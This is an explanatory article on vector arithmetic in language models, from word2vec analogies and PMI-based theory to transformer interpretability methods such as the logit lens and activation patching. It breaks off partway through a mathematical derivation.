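# Vector arithmetic on concepts in language models, from word2vec analogies to function vectors

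## What does it mean to add and subtract word vectors?

Vector arithmetic on words means adding and subtracting the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a language model uses in place of words. It became widely known in 2013 through word2vec, a program from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google that learns a vector for every word in a large body of text. The analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?" could apparently be solved by subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman*. The closest word to the result is *queen*, if the three words in the sum are excluded.

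Researchers have since applied the idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind current large language models. They add vectors to a network partway through its computation and check how the output changes. This works in some models for some relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, but not for others. Both lines of work rely on a small set of concepts, most of which come from earlier methods based on counting words.

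### Words as lists of numbers

In the 1950s, linguists such as Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but learns that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* appears near the same words.

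A computer can make a similar guess by counting. Two words co-occur when they appear close together, say within four words of each other, and a co-occurrence table records how often each pair does so in a corpus (a body of text). *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, an earlier draft chapter of the same textbook, gives these counts from Wikipedia:

| | pie | sugar | data | computer | result | total |
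|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1683 | 1670 | 85 | 3447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3982 | 3325 | 378 | 7703 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 5673 | 4997 | 473 | 11716 |

Each row is already a vector for its word. The row for *cherry* is (442, 25, 8, 2, 9). A full table would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and nearly all the entries would be zero.

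Raw counts favour common words. *Information* and *data* occur together 3,982 times and *cherry* and *pie* only 442 times, yet *pie* is clearly the more telling neighbour. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

If we treat the table as the whole corpus, *information* accounts for 0.6575 of all co-occurrences and *data* for 0.4842, so chance alone would put them together in 0.6575 × 0.4842 = 0.3184 of cases. The actual share is 0.3399, so the PMI is log₂(0.3399 / 0.3184), or about 0.09, which is barely above chance. *Cherry* and *pie* co-occur at about 21 times the chance rate (a PMI of 4.38), and *cherry* and *computer* at roughly a hundredth of the chance rate (−6.7). A pair that never co-occurs, such as *strawberry* and *computer*, has a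 PMI of minus infinity, so many programs replace all negative values with zero.

Cosine similarity compares two words by the directions of their vectors. It starts from the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both have large entries in the same places. The dot product can also be large because a vector is long, and frequent words have long count vectors. Dividing by both lengths removes that effect and leaves the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With only the columns for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*. Nearest-neighbour search calculates the cosine between a given word and every word in the vocabulary, then returns the words with the highest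 values.

A word embedding, the kind of vector word2vec produces, is a shorter replacement for a row of counts. It has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, some negative, and no single number has a clear meaning. Each word gets one fixed embedding, so *mouse* the rodent and *mouse* the device share a vector. In one set of embeddings from GloVe, a method from 2014, the nearest neighbours of *frog* are *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria* (a genus of frogs) and *leptodactylidae* (a family of frogs).

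The size of the context window affects which words are near each other. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg on *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, but with five they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. Nearness can thus mean "same kind of thing" or "same topic", and the same ambiguity affects the search for the answer to an analogy.

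### The parallelogram rule

Suppose that word vectors had only two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for maleness. Real embeddings have no such labelled axes, and these numbers are invented:

man = (1, 3), woman = (1, 1), king = (4, 3), queen = (4, 1)

Then king − man + woman = (4 − 1 + 1, 3 − 3 + 1) = (4, 1), which is exactly *queen*. The four points form a rectangle, which is a kind of parallelogram. The parallelogram rule is that for an analogy "a is to b as c is to d", b − a + c is close to d. The difference between the vectors of two related words is called their offset, so the rule means that pairs in the same relation have the same offset.

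The example has two readings. King − man equals queen − woman, and both are (3, 0), the offset from commoner to monarch. Queen − king also equals woman − man, and both are (0, −2), the offset from male to female. These are the same equation with its terms rearranged, so getting *queen* as the answer is no more evidence for a gender offset than for a royalty offset.

The rule is older than word2vec. David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed it in 1973 as a model for simple analogies such as "apple is to tree as grape is to vine".

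Real vectors never fit exactly, and a small misfit is enough to make the search return the wrong word. If *woman* moves to (1, 2.5) and *queen* to (4, 1.5) in the example above, the sum becomes (4, 2.5). This has a cosine of 0.980 with *queen* but 0.996 with *king*, so the nearest word is one of the words in the question. Real embeddings usually behave this way too. Jurafsky and Martin note that for "cherry is to red as potato is to what", the search returns *potato* or *potatoes* instead of *brown*. The usual remedy is input exclusion, which forbids the three question words as answers. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) applied it when they scored their analogies in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*.

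### The word "man" and the attribute "male"

Subtracting *man* from *king* removes much more than maleness. The vector for *man* reflects all the contexts in which the word occurs, so it also encodes adulthood, humanity, the grammar of a singular noun, and traces of phrases like *man the pumps* and *Isle of Man*. In the first set of invented coordinates, king − man is (3, 0), a point on the royalty axis where no word lies. Adding *woman* puts back most of what *man* and *woman* share.

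An older tradition in linguistics describes a word as a set of features. A king, for example, is royal, male, adult and human. Subtracting *man* (male, adult, human) leaves only "royal", and adding *woman* (female, adult, human) gives the features of *queen*. Embeddings do not contain such tidy features, but when the arithmetic works, the cancellation is roughly similar.

The attribute "male" is then a direction in the space, which a researcher has to estimate from words. The simplest estimate is *man* − *woman*, which cancels the parts the two vectors share. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) treats this difference as a gender vector that can be added to *queen* to give a point close to *king*. But the difference also contains some of the "humankind" sense of *man*, which *woman* lacks. Averaging over several pairs, such as *uncle* − *aunt* and *he*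 − *she*, should give a cleaner direction than any one pair.

Adding two word vectors is also different from adding an offset. Mikolov and colleagues found that Germany + capital, with no subtraction, lies close to *Berlin*. They attributed this to training, which relates a word's vector to the logarithms of its neighbours' probabilities. Adding two vectors therefore corresponds to multiplying two sets of probabilities. The product is high only for words that are likely neighbours of both, so the sum behaves loosely like a logical AND. The closest match for Vietnam + capital was *Hanoi*, but for Russian + river it was *Moscow*, with *Volga River* second.

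### How word2vec learns its vectors

The most relevant word2vec method here is skip-gram with negative sampling, which trains a classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from random words. The classifier's weights are the embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "tablespoon of apricot jam, a". With a window of two words on each side, *apricot* has four real neighbours: *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*. For each of these, the program draws a few random words from the vocabulary, perhaps *aardvark* and *seven*, and treats them as false neighbours.

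Every word has two vectors, a word vector *w* for its appearances at the centre of the window and a context vector *c* for its appearances as a neighbour. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is σ(c · w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each real pair, training tries to maximize

log σ(c_real · w) + Σ log σ(−c_random · w)

where the sum runs over the random words. The first term grows as the dot product of the real pair grows, and the second grows as the dot products of the random pairs shrink. A training step therefore moves the word vector for *apricot* a little towards the context vector for *jam*, and a little away from the one for *aardvark*. The context vectors move as well. How far a vector moves depends on the error. If the dot product of *apricot* and *jam* is 0, the estimate is 0.5 and the pull is half its maximum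 strength; if the estimate is already 0.99, *apricot* barely moves.

In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) give the reasons for using the random pairs and the second set of vectors. If the program trained only on real pairs, it could make all the vectors identical and long enough for their dot products to reach about 40. Every pair would then get a probability of nearly 1, and the vectors would not distinguish between words. The second set is useful because words rarely appear next to themselves. The classifier should therefore give the pair *dog* and *dog* a low probability, but if each word had only one vector, the score for that pair would be the dot product of a vector with itself, which cannot be negative. After training, users either discard the context vectors or add them to the word vectors.

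No term in this objective involves an analogy. Training handles one word and one neighbour at a time, and never compares the pair *France* and *Paris* with the pair *Italy* and *Rome*. Mikolov and colleagues point out that they supplied no supervised information about what a capital city is. But analogies did influence the choice of method. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which introduced skip-gram, Mikolov, Kai Chen, Greg Corrado and Jeffrey Dean set out to develop architectures that would do well on these vector operations.

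In February 2014, Goldberg and Levy asked why skip-gram's training objective produces good word vectors and answered, "We don't really know." Later that year, they linked skip-gram to pointwise mutual information (PMI).

### Inside a transformer

Word2vec produces a lookup table with one vector per word. A transformer language model like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a starting vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2). A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Unlike a word embedding, a hidden state depends on context, so *mouse* has a different hidden state after "the cat chased the" than after "click the left button of the".

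Layers add to these vectors instead of replacing them. A Northeastern University course page gives the first step as x₁ = x₀ + attention₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀), where MLP is another name for the feed-forward network. Each later layer does the same to the result of the one before, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Because transformers work by adding vectors, they are a natural place to look for vector arithmetic, but this does not imply that any relation is a fixed offset. Each layer uses a non-linear function to compute what it adds from the current hidden states, so it may add one vector for France and a quite different one for Japan.

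Attention heads and feed-forward networks make these additions. An attention head copies information from one token position to another. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. A feed-forward network computes an update for each position separately. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model predicts the next word from the hidden state at *the*, so attention heads must first bring information about Miles Davis to that position.

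After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and here *trumpet* should score highest. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer. If *trumpet* already ranks first halfway up the stack, the answer becomes readable at roughly that depth. The method is approximate because training only requires the final state to be readable in this way. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* also warns that a lens can score well by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces.

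Transformers can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "France: Paris, Italy: Rome, Japan:", a capable model continues with *Tokyo*, although the word "capital" never appears in the prompt. The weights do not change during the run, so whatever distinguishes this task from, say, naming each country's currency must be in the hidden states of that run.

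Reading a hidden state can show that it contains some information, but the network may never use that information. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, therefore separates representational evidence from causal evidence, which requires an intervention. The basic intervention is activation replacement, or patching. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the hidden state for *France* at some layer. She then runs "The capital of Italy is" and overwrites the state for *Italy* at that layer with the saved one. If the model now answers *Paris*, replacing the state was enough to change which country the answer was about. If it still answers *Rome*, attention heads had probably already copied what they needed to a later position. The researcher can also add a vector to the state instead of overwriting it, which is the closest thing in a transformer to the sum with *king*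 and *queen*.

### Offsets in the space, additions in the model

One can determine whether related pairs of words have the same offset by subtracting the vectors in each pair and comparing the differences. This question about geometry is easy to confuse with a question about mechanism, which is whether a model computes its answers by adding such an offset.

Only the geometric question makes sense for word2vec, because the program never solves analogies itself. Researchers do the arithmetic afterwards on the table of trained vectors. A transformer does produce its own answers, so both questions apply to it, and the answers could differ. Countries and capitals might form parallelograms in the embeddings while the network retrieves each capital separately and never uses the common offset. Or adding one vector in a middle layer might turn many countries into their capitals even though the pairs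 share no offset, because the later layers transform the result of the addition. Even when such an addition works, it only shows that the model can reach the answer that way. Researchers have to examine what the model's own components add without intervention to find out whether it normally does.

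## How well did king minus man plus woman hold up when tested?

The parallelogram rule began as a claim about how people solve analogies. In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested it using a three-dimensional map of animals that an earlier researcher had built from people's similarity ratings. They asked participants "a is to b as c is to what?" and had them rank four animals as answers. They predicted that people would prefer the animals closest to the parallelogram's fourth corner on the map, and the rankings largely matched this prediction.

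In later work with word embeddings, *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the rule with a large set of human ratings of how alike two relations are, and found that it fitted some semantic relations better than others. The paper also found evidence of limits that come from the geometry itself. A well-known limit of this kind for single words is that distance is the same in both directions, while people may accept "a is like b" more readily than "b is like a".

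Tests of word vectors usually require the program to pick an answer from its whole vocabulary rather than from four choices, so a random guess is almost never right and even a modest score looks impressive. The score also depends heavily on how the program searches for the answer.

### The two tests of 2013

Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, a language model that reads text word by word and carries information forward as it goes. They trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news. Their main test had 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" Accuracy was 34.7% with vectors of 640 numbers and 39.6% with combined vectors from several networks. The combined vectors did much better on verbs (62.2%) than on adjectives (23.9%).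 Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, reached at most 16.5% when trained on the same text.

The first word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced a larger test that became standard. It has 19,544 questions, 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists the number in each category. The first five categories below are semantic.

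| Category | Example pair | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | Abuja, Nigeria | 4,524 |
| US cities and states | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 |
| Currencies | Algeria, dinar | 866 |
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 506 |
| Gender | boy, girl | 506 |
| Nationalities | Albania, Albanian | 1,599 |
| Gerund to past tense | dancing, danced | 1,560 |
| Plural nouns | banana, bananas | 1,332 |
| Comparatives | bad, worse | 1,332 |
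| Superlatives | bad, worst | 1,122 |
| Base form to gerund | code, coding | 1,056 |
| Adjective to adverb | amazing, amazingly | 992 |
| Base form to third person | decrease, decreases | 870 |
| Opposites with *un-* | acceptable, unacceptable | 812 |

Mikolov and his co-authors listed word pairs for each category and joined two pairs to make each question. Their 68 American cities, for example, yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer was correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one, so synonyms counted as wrong. The search excluded the three words given in the question.

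When both were trained on the same 320 million words with vectors of the same size, skip-gram scored 55% on the semantic questions and 59% on the grammatical ones, while the recurrent network scored 9% and 36%. Skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers, trained on six billion words of Google News, had the best overall score in the paper, 65.6%.

That total is weak evidence about *king* and *queen*, because gender questions make up only 2.6% of the test. There are 506 of them, made by combining each of 23 word pairs with every other (23 × 22). Capitals account for 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions. McGregor, Purver and Wiggins (2016), in *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy*, point out that most of the semantic questions involve proper names, which tend to be less ambiguous than ordinary words. They tried some looser analogies on word2vec. For "elephant is to mouse as big is to what"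 it returned *huge*, and for "picture is to paint as story is to what" it returned *mexican_viagra_viagra*, presumably because the training text contained spam.

### Adding or multiplying similarities

The usual scoring rule picks the word d that maximizes

cos(d, b − a + c)

where d can be any word in the vocabulary except a, b and c. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this is less mysterious than it looks. If every word vector has length 1, the cosine of two words is just their dot product, and the length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate d. The rule therefore ranks the candidates by

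cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

For "man is to king as woman is to what", the program searches for a word similar to *king* and *woman* but dissimilar to *man*. This version of the formula has no offset, but it always gives the same answer as the first.

The three-part version also helps to explain some errors. Levy and Goldberg asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" and got *Mosul*, a city in Iraq, instead of *Iraq*. These are the cosines from their count-based vectors, which use pointwise mutual information:

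| Candidate | England | London | Baghdad | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, because Iraq and England are both countries, but this gives it an advantage of only 0.018. *Mosul* is more similar to *Baghdad*, which gives it an advantage of 0.038. The similarities to *Baghdad* dominate the sum because they are larger than the others.

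Levy and Goldberg's remedy was to multiply and divide instead:

cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. With multiplication, the ratios between similarities matter rather than the absolute gaps. *Iraq* is 58% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, while *Mosul* is only 18% more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is, so *Iraq* now scores higher than *Mosul*. Cosines between embeddings can be negative, which would distort the product, so Levy and Goldberg first rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

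On the word2vec question set, the multiplicative rule raised the score of word2vec's skip-gram vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%, and that of count-based vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. Vectors built from word counts, without a neural network, could therefore do slightly better than word2vec. This suggests that the analogies come from the co-occurrence statistics and that training only preserves them.

Neither rule fixed what Levy and Goldberg called default behaviour, in which one typical word keeps coming up as the wrong answer. Their skip-gram vectors gave *Fresno* as a wrong answer to 82 of the questions about cities and states. Wrong answers that came up at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of the embeddings' errors.

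### Averaging over many pairs

Averaging the offsets of many word pairs should cancel the quirks of any single pair, such as the trace of music in queen − king due to the rock band Queen. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* reports that using ten example pairs instead of one improved accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tested averaging more systematically, apparently unaware of the earlier result. They averaged the offsets of the other pairs in a category and added that average to the word in question. Skip-gram vectors rose from 75.1% to 80.3% on the standard test. GloVe vectors slipped from 79.6% to 79.1%, but the many questions about capitals dominate that total. When every category counts equally, GloVe rose from 67.8% to 74.2%, and skip-gram from 66.6% to 78.3%.

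The average of the differences between capital and country vectors equals the average capital vector minus the average country vector. This averaged offset would therefore be the same if the list paired Paris with Japan and Tokyo with France. It can move a point from the region of countries towards the region of capitals, but it doesn't encode which capital belongs to which country. For *France* to lead to *Paris*, their vectors must already be similar in some other respect.

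Drozd and colleagues turned this into a method that adds no offset. They trained a classifier to recognize members of the target class, such as capitals, and multiplied its estimate for each word by that word's cosine with *France*. The method did about as well as averaging on skip-gram vectors (79.8%). On vectors made by compressing a table of counts to 1,000 columns, it reached 74.6%, against 59.7% for averaging and 58.1% for a single pair. Those vectors evidently contained information that adding an offset often failed to recover.

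Averaged offsets have still found practical uses. In *Predicting drug-gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) used vectors trained on biomedical abstracts and averaged the offsets from drugs to the genes they target. They then added this average to a drug's vector to predict its targets, and report performance comparable to GPT-4's. They search only among genes for answers, so the method can never return the drug it started from.

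### The forbidden answers

That is a concern for most other tests. Linzen ran the standard questions on skip-gram vectors with and without excluding the input words as possible answers. The additive rule scored 60% when they were excluded. When they were allowed, the nearest word to b − a + c was c in 93% of cases, as if the answer to "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" were *scream*. It was b in another 5%, which leaves at most 2% for right answers.

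Geometry explains why. Suppose again that all word vectors have length 1, so that the word with the highest cosine is also the closest to the sum. The sum is c plus the offset b − a, so its distance from c is |b − a|. Its distance from the right answer, d, is the length of the difference between the two offsets, |(b − a) − (d − c)|. If both offsets are equally long, d is closer than c only when the angle between them is below 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost at right angles, so offsets 70 degrees apart are much closer in direction than random ones, yet the search would still return c. Linzen's 93% is therefore compatible with offsets that partly share a direction, but not with the nearly equal offsets that the parallelogram rule claims.

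Linzen accepts that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the three question words, so excluding them is a reasonable rule for a puzzle. But the exclusion makes the test weaker evidence about the shape of the space, because a correct answer may depend on which words are neighbours rather than on the offset. If *scream* is excluded and *screaming* is its nearest neighbour, almost any short offset will produce the right answer.

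To find out how often this happens, Linzen scored rules that leave out part of the sum. One ignores a and looks for the word nearest to b + c. Another ignores the example pair entirely and returns the nearest neighbour of c. He tried them on three sets of skip-gram vectors, trained with context windows of different sizes. The last two columns here come from subtracting his reported margins from the full scores:

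| Window (words on each side) | b − a + c | b + c | c alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 26 points lower, 32% | 33 points lower, 25% |

Plural nouns were the extreme case. With the five-word window, the nearest neighbour of the singular was the right plural 70% of the time. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, gave the right plural 45% of the time.

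Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Athens is to Greece" became "Greece is to Athens". Reversal changes only the sign of the offset, so a test of offsets alone should give the same score in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. Across the categories, the changes in accuracy correlated strongly (0.72) with the changes in the score of c alone, which again indicates that the test partly measures whether the answer is a close neighbour of c.

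*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) repeated the experiment without excluding the input words, using GloVe and word2vec vectors and a larger, more balanced test. The search again mostly returned c, and it returned the right answer about as rarely as any other word. With exclusion, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between c and the right answer grew. The multiplicative rule and the classifier method of Drozd and colleagues showed the same pattern, but the classifier method scored just as well without exclusion. This makes sense because a classifier trained to recognize capitals will reject *France* anyway.

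Distance doesn't explain every failure. Rogers and her co-authors also kept one target pair fixed, *marry* and *remarry*, and changed only the example pair. Of ten examples with the prefix *re-*, only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. *Acquire* and *reacquire* led to *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* to *betrothed*, and *adjust* and *readjust* to *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same each time, so the offsets between the example pairs must have differed, even though the prefix has a regular meaning.

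Excluding the input words can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. For "snow is to white as sugar is to what", the right answer is *white*, which cannot be returned because it is an input word. Rogers and colleagues found this problem in several categories, including the languages of countries and the colours of things.

Schluter (2018) raises a more basic problem in *The word analogy testing caveat*. She argues that, given the assumptions behind the embeddings, analogy tests "remain tests over randomness", and that the usual testing practices would distort the results even if the regularities were real. She also warns that the popular plots made with principal component analysis are poor evidence for analogies. One such plot, published by Mikolov and his colleagues in 2013, shows roughly parallel lines from countries to their capitals. Principal component analysis flattens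 the vectors onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so lines that look parallel in a plot can point in quite different directions in the hundreds of dimensions it leaves out.

### How much the offset adds

The offset still has some value. In Linzen's tests, the full sum beat every shortened rule in every category, though sometimes only just. The superlatives are better evidence for the offset than the plurals, because the shortened rules did badly on superlatives. The vectors with the two-word window scored lowest of the three sets on the usual measure, at 53% overall. But they gave the strongest evidence of consistent offsets, because 42 points of that score depended on the example pair, compared with 36 and 33 points for the wider windows.

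Levy and Goldberg's paper contains a more direct test of direction. Instead of looking for a word near the sum, one can look for a word d whose offset from c points the same way as the example:

cos(d − c, b − a)

The direction rule compares only the directions of the offsets, so it doesn't matter how far d is from c. When choosing from the whole vocabulary, it scored 14.5% on the standard questions, against 62.7% for the additive rule on the same vectors. For "man is to woman as king is to what", it tends to pick a female word that needn't be royal. But on another test, which supplies a list of related word pairs to rank, the direction rule scored 44.8% and the additive rule 38.5%. The direction of an offset therefore contains information about the relation, but seldom enough to pick out one word among 190,000. Much of the rest of the additive rule's success on the standard test comes from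 the answer's similarity to the question words.

Part of a headline score of 60 or 65% may therefore not depend on the full vector arithmetic. In Linzen's five-word vectors, 24 of the 60 points were available without any example of the relation. The other 36 required the example, but some of those came from its second word, b, alone. A search for a word similar to both *Greece* and *Oslo* may well find *Norway* without subtracting *Athens*.

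### Man, woman and the programmer

Outside linguistics, the scoring rule mattered most when researchers began to use analogies as evidence of prejudice. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) named their paper after the best-known example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They searched word2vec vectors trained on Google News for pairs of words whose difference pointed in the same direction as *she* minus *he*. They found harmless pairs, such as *sister* and *brother*, and stereotyped ones, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*.

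Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot (2020) replied in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* that such analogies had little chance of coming out neutral. The standard rule excludes every word in the question from the answer, so a program completing "man is to doctor as woman is to what" can't answer *doctor*. It would give that answer without the rule, but has to name a different word instead, and readers then mistake the difference for a sexist association.

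Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a different formula for their search, essentially the direction rule with a limit on how far apart the two words may be. But it also rules out the neutral answer, because the difference between *programmer* and *programmer* is a vector of zeros, which has no direction. A pair that repeats a word can therefore never receive a score.

The unrestricted answer is not evidence of fairness either. *Doctor* − *man* + *woman* is *doctor* plus the short offset from *man* to *woman*, and Linzen's results show that a search around such a point nearly always returns the starting word. It would probably return *doctor* even if that word's vector had a strong male association. Nissim and her co-authors accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they argue that analogies exaggerate some of these and may hide others.

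A better way to measure bias without a search is to take the direction from *he* to *she* and calculate how far along it each occupation lies. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this too, and *homemaker* and *nurse* came out near the female end. This ranking is much stronger evidence of bias than the analogy in their title, because no rule about forbidden answers affects it.

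## Why do word co-occurrence counts produce parallelograms?

In Linzen's tests, the offsets of related pairs pointed in partly the same direction. This modest regularity probably comes from the co-occurrence counts, since Levy and Goldberg's count vectors solved analogies about as well as skip-gram's. Several groups have tried to prove that these counts lead to parallelograms, and most of their proofs use a link between dot products and pointwise mutual information (PMI).

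### Skip-gram and the PMI table

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated the best dot product for each pair of words, assuming that all the dot products could vary independently. Take a word w and a context word c that occur together n times in the corpus. During training, the program also draws c as a random partner for w about m times. Here m is k times the number of co-occurrences that chance predicts, and k is the number of random words per real neighbour. The part of the training objective that depends on this pair is

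n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x)

where x is the dot product of the word vector and the context vector. This is largest when σ(x), the classifier's estimate that the pair is real, equals the actual share of real pairs, n / (n + m). That happens when eˣ = n / m, so the best dot product is

**w** · **c** = log(n / m) = PMI(w, c) − log k

with bold letters for vectors and natural logarithms. In the Wikipedia counts, *cherry* and *pie* occur together 442 times, and chance predicts about 21. With k = 5, the program would draw the pair at random about 106 times, so the best dot product is log(442 / 106), or 1.43.

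The values of PMI − log k form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Skip-gram never builds this table, but training adjusts the word and context vectors until their dot products approximate its entries. Writing a table as the product of two smaller ones is called factorization, which explains the phrase "implicit matrix factorization" in the paper's title.

### From equal ratios to a parallelogram

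Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning suggested how such a table could produce analogies when they introduced GloVe in 2014. In the version that Arora, Li and colleagues, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, give of their idea, *queen* completes the analogy because

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ≈ p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

for every word c. Here p(c | king) is the probability of finding c in a small window around *king*. For neutral words such as *walks* and *food*, both sides are close to 1. For *he* and *Henry* both are above 1, and for *she*, *dress* and *Elizabeth* both are below 1.

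Suppose that the two ratios are exactly equal for every c. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

log p(c | king) − log p(c | queen) = log p(c | man) − log p(c | woman)

Since PMI(w, c) = log p(c | w) − log p(c), we can subtract log p(c) from each of the four terms and get

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c)

At skip-gram's optimum, each PMI is a dot product plus log k. The four copies of log k cancel, which leaves

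**king** · **c** − **queen** · **c** = **man** · **c** − **woman** · **c**

or, with everything on one side,

(**king** − **queen** − **man** + **woman**) · **c** = 0

The vector in brackets is therefore at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, meaning every point in it is a weighted sum of them, only the zero vector is at right angles to them all. The vector in brackets is then zero, so **king** − **queen** = **man** − **woman**, and the four words form a parallelogram.

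Each step also works in reverse, so an exact parallelogram implies equal ratios. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved this equivalence for skip-gram. According to the paper, earlier work had given no reason to expect the ratio rule to hold for any method except GloVe, whose creators had designed it around that rule.

The spanning condition is easy to meet, because there are usually far more context vectors than dimensions. The way word2vec draws its random words doesn't affect the result. In practice it draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 0.75, which replaces log p(c) with a different term, but that term also depends only on c, so it cancels.

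In the third equation of the proof, the four words' rows in the PMI table already have equal offsets, so they form a parallelogram. Allen and Hospedales (2019) make the same point in *Analogies Explained* about their own theory, which they prove for the PMI table before any compression. This is why Levy and Goldberg's count vectors could solve analogies without any training.

The proof also assumes, less plausibly, that the ratios match for every context word and that the dot products reproduce the PMI table exactly. The ratios can't match exactly in real text, because *king* occurs near *Martin Luther* and *queen* near *bee*, and *man* and *woman* have no counterparts to these phrases.

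### Too few dimensions for an exact fit

A table's rank is the number of dimensions needed to reproduce it exactly. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, points out that embeddings have between 100 and 1,000 dimensions, while the table's rank typically equals the vocabulary size, which is more than 100,000.

Levy and Goldberg measured the resulting shortfall in skip-gram's training objective on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 5, the objective was 39.3% away from its best possible value at 100 dimensions, 36.0% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000. With k = 15, the gap was between 6% and 8% at all three sizes. These errors fall mostly on rare word pairs, because an error on a frequent pair worsens the objective more.

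A better fit doesn't guarantee better analogies. Levy and Goldberg also tried the full table, with negative entries replaced by zero. It came within 0.0001% of the optimum but did better than skip-gram on only one of two analogy tests.

When Arora and colleagues fitted word vectors directly to PMI, the weighted average error was 17% per dot product. Scoring one candidate answer involves six dot products, and the best candidate usually beats the runner-up by less than the approximation error. They argue that the search should therefore fail often, but it doesn't. To explain why, they proposed a model of how people produce text.

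### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues model a writer's current topic as a "discourse vector" that takes a small random step after every word. When the topic is **t**, the probability of producing word w is proportional to exp(**t** · **w**), so words whose vectors point in the direction of the topic are more likely. Dividing exp(**t** · **w**) by Z, its sum over the whole vocabulary, gives the probability.

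Usually Z would depend on the topic. But the model assumes that the word vectors are isotropic, or evenly spread in all directions, so that every topic has roughly the same mix of words around it and Z is almost constant. Since the topic hardly moves between neighbouring words, the probability of seeing w next to v is the average of exp(**t** · (**w** + **v**)) / Z² over all topics. In d dimensions, this gives approximately

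log p(w, v) = |**w** + **v**|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) = |**w**|² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(v) from the first line leaves only the cross term of the square:

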